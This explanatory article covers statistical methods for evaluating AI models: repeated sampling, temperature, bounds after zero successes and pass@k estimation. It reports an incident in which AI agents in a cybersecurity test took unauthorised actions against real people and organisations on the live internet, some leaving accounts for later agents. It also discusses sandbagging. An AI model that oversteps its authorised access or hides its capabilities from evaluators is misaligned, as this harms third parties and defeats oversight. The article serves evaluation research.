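# Repeated Sampling and Randomised Exploration as Ways to Find Hidden Capabilities in AI Evaluations

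## What is a stochastic policy, and what does it mean for a capability to be hidden?

Repeated sampling means running a model on the same task many times. A language model picks its words partly at random, so two runs on identical instructions can end differently, and one run shows only one of the things the model might have done. In randomised exploration, the evaluator also varies the settings that control the randomness, or starts the model partway through the task and lets it try different continuations. Both matter most in dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something that would cause serious harm, such as completing an attack on a computer network.

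The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran such an evaluation in 2026 on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The task was to take over a simulated company network in a 32-step attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before. An evaluator who ran only one attempt would probably have recorded a failure and missed the capability. If that attempt had happened to succeed, the evaluator might have wrongly concluded that the model could take over such networks reliably.

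### How a model produces a run

A policy is the rule by which a model or agent chooses its next action. A language model's actions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The policy is stochastic if it draws each action at random from a probability distribution. A run is one complete attempt at a task from its start state, and the success rate, p, is the true probability that one run succeeds at a given task under fixed conditions. Evaluators can't observe p directly, but they can estimate it from the fraction of runs that succeed, such as 3 out of 10.

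At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score. A formula, the softmax, then turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i and T is a setting known as the temperature, the probability of token i is

exp(z_i / T) ÷ (the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j).

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this through for a customer-support agent with four possible next moves, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. In rounded percentages, the chances of each move are:

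| Next move | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate the case | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask for clarification | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

A low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it. The model's scores are the same in all three columns, but the chance of a denial rises from about one in a thousand to about one in thirteen. Greedy decoding, which temperature 0 is meant to produce, always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random.

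Most systems also remove unlikely tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to a threshold, often 0.9 or 0.95. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that temperature leaves every token with some chance, however small, whereas truncation removes the least likely tokens entirely. This difference matters a good deal for evaluation. With top-p at 0.9 and temperature 1, the agent in the table keeps its first three options and never denies a request, however many times it is run.

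The model appends each chosen token to the text and uses the extended text to score candidates for the next one, so an early choice affects everything that follows. In an agent (a model in a loop that lets it use tools), the choice can also affect what happens outside the text, because software interprets the output as a command. Two runs that differ by a few tokens may call different tools, get different results and never converge.

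Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, measured how much a single token can affect a model's final answer. They took a finished answer from GPT-3.5, went back to each token in turn, substituted the probable alternatives and resampled the rest of the text many times. In many answers they found "forking tokens", where the likely outcome changed abruptly. On one trivia question, the correct name, Robin Tunney, was the most likely final answer until the 34th token, where a wrong name became the most likely. Some forking tokens were even punctuation marks or spaces. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and current models may fork at different tokens, but they still mostly write one token at a time, each conditioned on those before it.

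### A fork with two branches

Suppose that success on a task depends on the approach a model chooses at the first step. The model gives probability 0.6 to an approach that leads to a dead end and 0.4 to the only approach that works, and it always finishes the task after choosing the working approach. Greedy decoding always picks the dead end, so its success rate is 0%. Sampling from the same model at temperature 1 on the same task succeeds in 40% of runs.

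The success rate changes with the sampling settings. It is 31% at temperature 0.5 and 45% at temperature 2. No temperature raises it above 50%, because a higher temperature only moves the two options toward equal probability. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.5 keeps only the dead end, which brings the rate back to 0%. A success rate therefore depends on both the model and its settings, and a report that omits the settings doesn't fully describe what was measured.

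The most probable next token can be the wrong choice because greedy decoding maximises the probability of each token, not of the whole sequence. Suppose the dead end has probability 0.6 and splits into ten continuations of probability 0.1 each, while the working branch has probability 0.4 and leads to one continuation of probability 0.9. The best complete sequence through the dead end then has probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the best one through the working branch has 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) describes generation as a search down a tree in which greedy decoding keeps one branch at every level, so it can discard a good sequence near the root and can't go back for it.

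Something close to this happens in real models. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) gave 100 school arithmetic problems to PaLM-2 Large, a Google model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Greedy decoding solved 44% of them. They then forced each of the ten most probable first tokens in turn, decoded greedily from there, and kept the answer with the largest probability margin over the alternatives. This method solved 72%. In one problem, the greedy path gave a wrong price immediately, while the path from the tenth-ranked first token worked through the sum step by step and got it right. The selection didn't use the correct answers, so the gain can't come from having ten chances to guess.

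The same study shows that the 0.6/0.4 example does not hold for sampling in general. On Mistral-7B, a smaller model, greedy decoding solved 9.9% of problems of this kind, ordinary sampling at temperature 0.7 solved 7.5%, and forcing the first token solved 25.1%. Wang and Zhou's explanation is that the model's probabilities favour an immediate answer so heavily that ordinary sampling rarely picks a first token that leads anywhere else. The useful branch had a probability far below 0.4. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) also reports that when the top-ranked path was wrong, the next few were mostly wrong in much the same way, and correct paths became common only further down the ranking.

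Sampling can also lower a score because it sometimes takes a less likely branch that fails. If the working branch in the example has probability 0.6 and the dead end 0.4, greedy decoding succeeds every time, while sampling succeeds in 60% of runs. The single greedy run then overstates the model's ability, at least if users will run it at temperature 1. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), a polemic against deterministic testing, claims that testing one fixed output per prompt both understates what models can do and hides how easily they fail when someone rewords the prompt.

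Greedy decoding isn't perfectly repeatable in practice. Servers process requests in batches, and a batch's contents can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can change the rounding. Hydari and Iqbal explain that when two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can decide between them, and the texts diverge from there. This isn't a reliable form of exploration, because it can flip a near-tie of 0.500 against 0.499 but will practically never flip 0.6 against 0.4.

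### Why a capability stays unseen

A capability is hidden if the model could perform the task under conditions that someone could realistically bring about, and the test has not shown it. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes three small cases that fit the definition well. A small Llama model got three arithmetic problems wrong. When the researchers damped its general preference for common words, its choice changed at one token, to an alternative that it had already ranked second or third, and the rest of the solution came out right. The change supplied no arithmetic that the model lacked. (Three illustrative cases prove little about how common this is.)

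If a model fails a task in ten out of ten runs, it may simply be unable to do the task. If it does have the capability, there are three different reasons why the evaluator might not have seen it.

Success may just be rare. If a model succeeds on 5% of runs, all ten runs in a set will fail about 60% of the time. Evaluators can do more runs, or start runs from a prepared state partway through the task to focus effort on the part where runs usually fail.

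A capability can also be hidden because the test conditions suit the model badly. The 0.6/0.4 model, for example, fails every time under greedy decoding but succeeds 40% of the time when its answers are sampled. A missing tool, a confusing prompt or a length limit that stops the model halfway can also hide a capability. The remedy is elicitation, which means bringing a model's test performance up to what it can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as prompting the model to break a task down, giving it access to a command line or the internet, and generating several candidate answers and choosing the best. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

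A capability can also stay hidden when a test requires a different skill first. Mythos Preview at first failed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part. AISI noted that this didn't necessarily show the model was bad at industrial attacks. AISI reports that a later checkpoint (a newer saved version of the model) finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The two versions may differ in ability, so this doesn't show what the earlier one could have done.

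The remaining reason is that the model withholds the capability. Researchers call this sandbagging, which means performing below one's true capability in an evaluation, either strategically or because training produced the behaviour. More runs under the same conditions may only produce more poor performance, and a clearer prompt may not help either, because the model isn't confused. Evaluators can instead try to disrupt the withholding, for instance by training the model further on correct solutions or by making small random changes to its parameters.

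Ten failures look the same whatever caused them, so an evaluator can easily choose the wrong remedy. For example, running a greedy test another thousand times uses a lot of compute and gives no new information.

The opposite danger is that elicitation creates an ability instead of revealing one. Wang and Zhou found that worked examples in the prompt seemed to teach the model how to solve complex artificial tasks, whereas on many ordinary tasks they brought out reasoning the model was already capable of. Whether such teaching counts against an evaluation depends on the evaluation's purpose. If a malicious user could write the same examples, the risk is real wherever the skill came from. But if writing them takes an expert, the result shows what the model can do with an expert's help. AISI therefore relates its elicitation work to the skills and resources of different kinds of attacker.

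### Capability and propensity

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes what a model can do, its capability, from what it tends to do, its propensity. In an evaluation, capability means performance under favourable conditions, and propensity means how often a behaviour appears unprompted under ordinary conditions.

Philosophers have offered a stricter account of capability. On the version that *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports, a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Whether 3 successes in 10 count as reliable probably depends on the use. That rate is enough for an attacker who can try ten times and loses nothing by failing, but it is much less useful to one whose first failure raises the alarm.

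Repeated runs can measure either capability or propensity, depending on the test conditions. In the network test, AISI explicitly directed the model to attack and gave it access, so the fraction of successes estimates a capability. If the same model were told to do routine maintenance on the same network a thousand times, the fraction of runs in which it attacked anyway would estimate a propensity. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but an evaluator measuring capability may tune the temperature, the prompt and the tools to make success as frequent as possible. The same tuning would spoil a measurement of propensity, which concerns the settings people actually use.

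*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that existing propensity tests conflate propensity with capability when the test situations vary in difficulty. Suppose that a model attempts an unprompted attack in 2% of runs and completes 30% of the attacks it attempts. An evaluator who counts only completed attacks sees 6 in a thousand runs, and can't tell this model from one that attempts far more often and nearly always fails. If a successor completed 90% of its attempts, the count would rise to 18 in a thousand even if it was no more inclined to attack. Counting attempts separately from successes avoids the confusion, provided that attempts can be recognised in the logs.

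### Where the methods come from

Three lines of work are relevant here, each developed for a different problem. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, so it must explore enough to find them. Researchers usually encouraged exploration by mixing in random actions or sampling from a stochastic policy. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) added a memory of promising states, which its Go-Explore algorithms return to before exploring further. Code generation was simpler because a computer can check a program by running it. Researchers sampled many programs for each problem and reported pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. Engineers needed to estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in a practical number of simulations. Rare-event simulation does this by dividing the path to failure into stages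 and estimating the chance of passing each one.

Exploration research, pass@k and rare-event methods all need adjustment before they can be applied to AI evaluation. In exploration research, finding a solution once is enough, but a solution found after a million random restarts may be weak evidence of what a user would encounter. Pass@k requires a grader that can recognise a success, which is simple for a program with tests and much harder for something such as a plan for a laboratory experiment. Rare-event methods need to restart the process from intermediate states, but nobody can exactly copy the situation once an agent has been working on a live network or with a person.

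## How much can a single evaluation run miss?

Most published scores for AI agents come from a single run, in which the agent tries each benchmark task once and the evaluator reports the percentage it solved. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much such a score varies when the evaluator repeats the whole test without changing anything.

Bjarnason and colleagues used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent has to repair the program, and automated tests decide whether it succeeded. The researchers used three models: Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for programming; and Devstral-2, a larger programming model. They put each model into two scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools), which gave six agents. Each agent went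 through the benchmark ten times at its recommended temperature and ten times at temperature 0, for a total of 120 passes through the benchmark, or 60,000 individual runs.

Across the twelve combinations of agent and temperature, the gap between the best and worst of ten identical rounds ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Four of the combinations look like this:

| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Mean score | Standard deviation | Worst to best round |
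|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 1.4 | 21.4% to 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 19.8% to 25.2% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 | 28.8% to 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 1.0 | 18.2% to 21.4% |

Two tests of the same agent could therefore differ by three points, which a developer could report as an improvement. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical spread of 1.5 points, an evaluator needs about nine rounds per agent to detect a real two-point difference with 80% probability, and 36 rounds to detect a one-point difference. A five-point difference takes two rounds and a ten-point difference takes one, so a single round of 500 tasks is enough to show whether one agent is much better than another.

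The average is this steady because lucky and unlucky results mostly cancel out. If task i has success rate p_i and the runs are independent, the standard deviation of the score over N tasks is

√(the sum of p_i × (1 − p_i)) ÷ N.

For 500 tasks that each succeed 30% of the time, the standard deviation of the score is about 2 points. Scores on real benchmarks vary somewhat less, because many tasks are ones an agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails, which add almost nothing to the sum. For a single task with a 30% success rate, the standard deviation is 46 points. Dangerous-capability evaluations are often much closer in size to one task than to 500. AISI's simulated company network, for example, was one task.

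### Why temperature 0 does not make runs identical

Setting the temperature to 0, as many evaluators do to remove variation, didn't reduce it in this study. The standard deviation at temperature 0 ran from 1.0 to 1.8 points, exceeded 1.5 for at least three of the six agents, and was never smaller than at the recommended temperature.

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but the order in which the hardware adds numbers can still change the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Each token's score comes from a huge number of such additions, and their order can vary with the batch, the hardware and the software's optimisations.

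Rounding can change which token the model picks only when the top tokens almost tie, but an agent may write thousands of tokens in one run, so a near-tie will probably occur somewhere. In the study, half of all pairs of DeepSWE-preview runs had diverged by about token 5 at temperature 1 and by about token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were token 9 at its recommended temperature and token 32 at temperature 0. Tools can also add variation, for instance when a command takes longer in one run than in another.

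Qwen3-32B failed a coding task in one run and solved it in another, though both runs used temperature 0. The task was to add a method to a class called Paginator in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens. The first then continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second "Let me check the Django source code", and neither sentence looks like the better plan. In the first run, the agent searched a single file and later inserted the method where it broke the program's syntax. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and solved the task. An evaluator who ran the task once at temperature 0 could have got either result, and might well have assumed the model would always produce it.

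Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the performance being measured. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points on the nano-agent scaffold, about a third of its score, when the temperature fell from 1 to 0. Devstral-2 scored about the same at 0 (63.8%) as at its recommended temperature of 0.2 (63.5%). So an evaluator can't assume that temperature 0 is neutral, or predict its effect on one model from its effect on another.

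### Stable averages, unstable tasks

An average score can stay almost constant across runs while individual results change. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *AgentLens*. Their benchmark for coding assistants has 16 scenarios, each run once with a neutral simulated user and once with an irritable one, for a total of 32 test points. They ran the full set five times with the same configuration of GLM-5.1, which they chose because it was good enough to finish many scenarios but inconsistent enough to show variation.

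The overall index, on a scale from 0 to 100, had a mean of 67.28 and a standard deviation of only 0.94. Judged by that figure, one round is plenty. The formal checks, such as whether the program's tests passed, gave a different picture:

| Rounds passed out of five | Number of test points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 |

Sixteen of the 32 points passed in some rounds and failed in others. Podivilov and colleagues call this a small set of unstable points, which is a generous way to describe half the benchmark. The index hardly moved because the flips partly cancelled and because the formal checks make up only one of its six components. (The other five are ratings by a language model that reviews the whole session.)

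On average, a single round would have recorded about eight of the 16 unstable points as failures, although the agent could pass all 16, and about eight as passes, although the agent couldn't reliably repeat them. The average looks fine because the two errors are about the same size here.

On longer tasks the swings can be larger. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaaS-Bench*, tested agents on office work in real business software, with tasks that mostly take more than 100 steps. Each task has a list of weighted checkpoints, and the score is the share that the agent passes. Three models attempted one task, the processing of an expense claim, three times each:

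| Run | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

An evaluator who saw only the first run would rank Qwen far above Gemini, but the third run alone would reverse the order. On a second task, about a staff grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.214, 0.679 and 0.000. Shi and colleagues restored the software to the same starting state before every run. They attribute the swings to early choices, such as which application to open first or whether to retry a form that kept failing. An agent that spends 50 steps on an unproductive approach may not have enough steps left to recover.

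They also suggest that Doubao's three identical scores point to a fixed failure instead of bad luck, but three runs are too few to show this. If Doubao had a one-in-three chance of doing well in each run, in line with Gemini's one good run out of three, it would still do poorly three times in a row about 30% of the time.

Shi and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common such swings are. Taking the best of three attempts raised the average score of four models by roughly 8 points over a single attempt. The scores give partial credit, so the variation on the expense claim is between getting most of the way and getting almost nowhere. A run that scored 0.80 still failed the task in the strict sense, and the best model in the study completed fewer than 4% of the 106 tasks.

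### Safety tests with repeated prompts

In a safety test, the evaluator usually hopes the model will refuse, but a small sample can miss an unsafe answer. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, adapted a method from electronics, where engineers stress a component to expose its rare faults sooner. He took 90 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, five from each of 18 risk categories such as fraud and privacy violations. Four models answered each prompt three times at temperature 0, which is close to normal benchmark practice, and then 100 times at the same temperature. Another language model graded the answers.

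In the three-answer test, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B looked almost equally safe, scoring 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. But across 9,000 answers each, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B failed 7.8% of the time.

Those totals cover different kinds of failure. Most of Gemma's were answers that didn't explicitly refuse a harmful request but gave no clear harmful guidance either. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's were incoherent text. If only harmful answers count, the rates fall to 5.4% for Gemma and 1.3% for GPT-OSS-20B. The gap between the models remains and is wider in relative terms.

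The extra 97 answers per prompt can't fully explain the gap between the two tests, because three answers per prompt estimate the same average failure rate as 100 do, only less precisely. The short test gave 1 point for a safe answer, half a point for a missing refusal and nothing for harm or gibberish. Scored that way, Gemma's 9,000 answers would average about 0.88, well below the short test's 0.978. A test with 270 answers is unlikely to be off by that much through chance, so some other difference between the tests must account for part of the gap. The study is therefore weak evidence about how much a shallow test understates the overall failure rate.

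Sampling more answers per prompt does help an evaluator find the prompts that produce unsafe answers. If a model answers a prompt unsafely 5% of the time, a test of three answers will contain no unsafe ones in 86% of cases, while a test of a hundred will contain none in fewer than 1% of cases.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), a second version of the work, gives different figures. It reports about 225 prompts, with no failure in three answers for 81.7% of prompt-model pairs. Under repetition, failure rates differed by up to a factor of two between models with similar benchmark scores, and for most prompts the estimates settled only after 20 to 50 answers. The same author tested the same four models with the same method, so this isn't independent confirmation.

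### Ten runs out of 122

The clearest example of rare behaviour comes from AISI, which ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in ten of those runs an agent took unauthorised actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. The report lists 19 such actions, and AISI found no evidence that they caused real harm.

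An evaluator who picked one of the 122 runs at random would have seen no sign of this about 92% of the time. Even with ten runs picked at random, the evaluator would have seen no sign of it about 41% of the time.

The overall rate of 8% combines very different rates for individual models. By subtraction, nine of Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) contained unsanctioned actions, so a single run of that model would have shown none about four times in five. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs (3%) contained such actions, and AISI identified none in the other five models' 44 runs.

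The challenge results would not have revealed the behaviour either, since they only show whether the agent solved the challenge. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the test system, and staff then searched all the runs with automated scans and by hand. Repeating the runs made the behaviour likely to occur at least once, but somebody still had to look for it in the records.

The 21% can't be assumed to hold in ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, though agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions belong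 to one sustained line of activity. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

The five models with clean records averaged about nine runs each, which is too few to show that they behave better than Mythos 5.

### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose a model attempts one task n times under the same conditions and fails every time. A "success" here is whatever event the evaluator is looking for, such as a solved task or an unauthorised action. If the success rate is p and the runs are independent, each run fails with probability 1 − p, and all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n.

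A low p makes a row of failures likely and a high p makes it unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out every value of p under which the observed result would happen less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking the nth root of both sides and rearranging gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the upper bound on the success rate at 95% confidence. For ten failures, 0.05^(1/10) is 0.741, so the bound is about 26%. Other numbers of runs give the following bounds:

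| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For about 30 or more runs, the bound is close to 3 divided by n. For nine runs it is 28%, which is above the 21% that AISI's figures imply for Mythos 5. A model that took no unauthorised actions in nine runs could therefore still take them as often as Mythos 5 did.

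An evaluator who has seen ten failures can't rule out that a user of the deployed model would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. At the bound's success rate of 26%, the chance that ten further attempts all fail is again 0.741^10, or 5%. A user who can try thousands of times would probably succeed even if the success rate per attempt were far lower.

The 26% figure is an upper bound, not an estimate of the likely rate. A model that can't do the task at all also fails ten times out of ten, so an evaluator who reports "up to 26%" as if it were the likely rate makes the model sound more capable than the evidence suggests. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 26%, fewer than 5% of ten-run tests would end in ten failures. It isn't the probability that the true rate is below 26%. To say how probable a given rate is, the evaluator would also need to judge which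 rates were plausible before the test, for example from an earlier model's results.

The same reasoning applies when all n runs succeed. The lowest success rate that the evaluator can't rule out is then 0.05^(1/n), which is 74% for ten runs. With only one run, a failure leaves open any success rate up to 95%, and a success leaves open any rate from 5% upwards.

All of this assumes the runs are independent. Broadwater warns that answers may be correlated, for instance through temporary conditions on the server, and that estimates which ignore this will look more precise than they are. If a tool was broken on the afternoon of the test, all ten runs may fail for the same reason and provide little more evidence than one run would. If a server repeats a greedy run exactly, ten failures show only that this one path fails, and they put no limit on how often the model would succeed at another temperature.

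## How does the chance of a success grow with the number of attempts?

An attacker who can try a hundred times may need only one success. For such a user, the relevant figure is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts. It is one minus the chance that they all fail:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success rate of one run | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
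| 30% | 97% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, doubling the number of attempts k nearly doubles the chance of at least one success, as long as k is well below 1/p. That chance is about 63% at k = 1/p and about 95% at k = 3/p.

Pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, is p^k, so it falls as k grows, while the chance of at least one success rises. A model with a 30% success rate has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but only about a six-in-a-million chance of succeeding in all ten, so it would be useless to a company that needs it to work every time.

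The formula assumes that attempts don't influence each other. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) notes that this assumption excludes methods in which the model learns from earlier attempts, for instance by repairing a program after reading the error message. A real campaign that uses such a method could succeed sooner than pass@k suggests. Faulty grading can also distort pass@k.

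### Estimating pass@k from a fixed number of runs

Suppose an evaluator runs a task 20 times, sees 2 successes and wants to know pass@5. The obvious method is to put the observed rate of 10% into the formula, which gives 1 − 0.9^5 = 0.410.

On average, this method underestimates pass@k. The failure probability (1 − p)^k is a curve that bends upwards, so an observed success rate that is too low raises the estimated failure probability by more than a rate that is too high by the same amount lowers it. If the true success rate is 10%, the true pass@5 is 0.410, but the estimates from many 20-run tests would average 0.378.

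The standard estimator avoids this bias. It looks at every possible group of k runs among the n that the evaluator has, and takes the share of groups with at least one success. If c of the n runs succeeded, this share is

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In the example, there are 15,504 groups of five runs, and 8,568 of them contain no success, so the estimate is 1 − 8,568/15,504 = 0.447. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, credit the estimator to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on code generation.

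"Unbiased" only means that the estimates are right on average over many tests. A single estimate can still be far off. Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance, which for one task is the sum, over r from 1 to k, of

w_r × [(1 − p)^(2k − r) − (1 − p)^(2k)].

Here w_r is the probability that two randomly chosen groups of k runs have exactly r runs in common. The overlaps matter because groups that share runs aren't independent. For 20 runs, k = 5 and a true success rate of 10%, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.23. That is about six times the gap between the two estimates, 0.447 and 0.410, so for one task the choice of estimator matters much less than the number of runs. The choice matters more across hundreds of tasks, because averaging tends to cancel out random errors but not bias.

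The estimate also becomes noisier as k approaches n. With the same 20 runs and the same success rate, its standard deviation rises from 0.07 at k = 1 to 0.33 at k = 20. At k = 20 all the runs form a single group, so the estimate is 1 if any run succeeded and 0 otherwise.

After 20 failures, the estimator gives 0 for every k, and the variance formula, applied to the observed rate of 0%, gives a standard error of 0. Milletarì and Kundu warn that this doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. The bound for zero successes allows a success rate of up to 14% after 20 failures, and so a pass@5 of up to 53%.

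### Averages over tasks of different difficulty

Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, one with a success rate of 0.5 and the other with a success rate of 0.001. With 100 attempts at each, the model will almost certainly solve the first and has a 9.5% chance of solving the second, so pass@100 averages about 0.55. If an evaluator pools the runs first, the success rate is about 0.25 and the formula gives a pass@100 of almost 1, because pooling counts the easy task's successes towards the hard task's success rate.

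The evaluator should therefore estimate pass@k for each task and then average the results. This average can behave quite differently from the single-run score. Milletarì and Kundu compared versions of Qwen-3.8-27b from before and after further reinforcement learning on about 500 business tasks. The training raised the mean success rate by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the type of business. At pass@5 the difference between the versions was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 they were almost indistinguishable. The training seems mostly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. An evaluator who relied on single runs would have overstated how much the training added to the model's capabilities.

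Running each task more times doesn't make up for having few tasks if the evaluator wants to generalise beyond the benchmark. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu found a standard error of 0.073 for the mean success rate. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 0.025, about a third of the correct figure.

### Where the power law came from

In 2024, Brown and colleagues published *Large Language Monkeys*, a study in which they sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from the language models of the time. The average pass@k rose far more slowly than the formula for one task would suggest. Its negative logarithm followed a power law,

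−log(average pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b),

with constants a and b that depended on the model and the benchmark. When few problems remain unsolved, the left-hand side is roughly the unsolved share. If b is 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts only halve it.

The finding looked odd, because the chance of failing any one problem shrinks exponentially, by the same factor with each extra attempt. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this on 128 competition mathematics problems with the Pythia models, a family of small open models. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, while the average over the problems followed a power law.

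One explanation for slow improvement with more attempts is that a benchmark can contain many very hard problems. Suppose the problems' success rates p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then the integral of (1 − p)^k over all p, which is 1/(k + 1). On average, 10% of the problems remain unsolved after 9 attempts, 1% after 99, and 0.1% after 999. If every problem had a success rate of 50% instead, only 0.2% would remain after 9 attempts. With evenly spread rates, the easy problems are solved quickly, and those left mostly have success rates below about 1/k. How fast the average can improve therefore depends on how many problems have success rates near zero.

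Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of problems' per-attempt success rates p is proportional to p^(b − 1) near zero, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b). Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a power law in the average unsolved share implies this distribution of very hard problems. Research on how often repeated attempts overcome models' refusals found the same power law for most models, with one exception that had no very hard cases.

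The power law therefore describes a collection of tasks. It doesn't apply to a dangerous-capability evaluation with a single task, such as AISI's simulated company network, at least if the attempts are independent and the conditions stay fixed. An evaluator who expected the chance of success on that task to grow as slowly as a benchmark average would underestimate what a few hundred more attempts could achieve.

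### Forecasting pass@k from a small budget

The standard estimator of pass@k is undefined when k is larger than n, the number of runs per task, because it requires choosing k different runs from those n. An evaluator with 50 runs per task therefore has to extrapolate to estimate pass@1000.

The usual way to extrapolate pass@k was to estimate its average for every k up to n, plot the results on logarithmic axes, and extend a straight line through them. Kazdan and colleagues find four faults in this method. The points all come from the same runs and differ in precision, but ordinary regression treats them as independent and equally precise. Some sets of tasks don't follow a power law. Where a power law does hold, it may hold only for values of k larger than the evaluator has tested.

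The last fault can cause large errors. Suppose the unsolved share after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.2. It falls from 100% at one attempt to 15% at ten, and the first term is the larger one over this range. A straight line through those two points on log-log axes predicts that 0.4% will remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The true share is 2.6%, about seven times higher, because the second term shrinks more slowly and is by then the larger one. An evaluator who relied on the line would therefore overestimate the model's capability.

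Kazdan and colleagues instead model the spread of success rates directly. They assume that each task's success rate comes from a beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Given a task's success rate, the number of successes in its runs follows the binomial distribution. Combining the two gives the beta-binomial distribution, in which the probability of s successes in b runs is

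C(b, s) × B(s + α, b − s + β) ÷ B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, a standard integral. The evaluator finds the α and β that make the observed counts most probable, and then forecasts

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) ÷ B(α, β).

For large k, the unsolved share in this model shrinks in proportion to k^(−α), so a small α means many very hard tasks. The method uses raw counts, so no successes in five runs is much weaker evidence of difficulty than no successes in 500. Schaeffer and colleagues had fitted a similar curve after sorting the observed rates into bins. According to Kazdan and colleagues, the binning put too much weight on very hard tasks and made the forecasts of pass@k too low.

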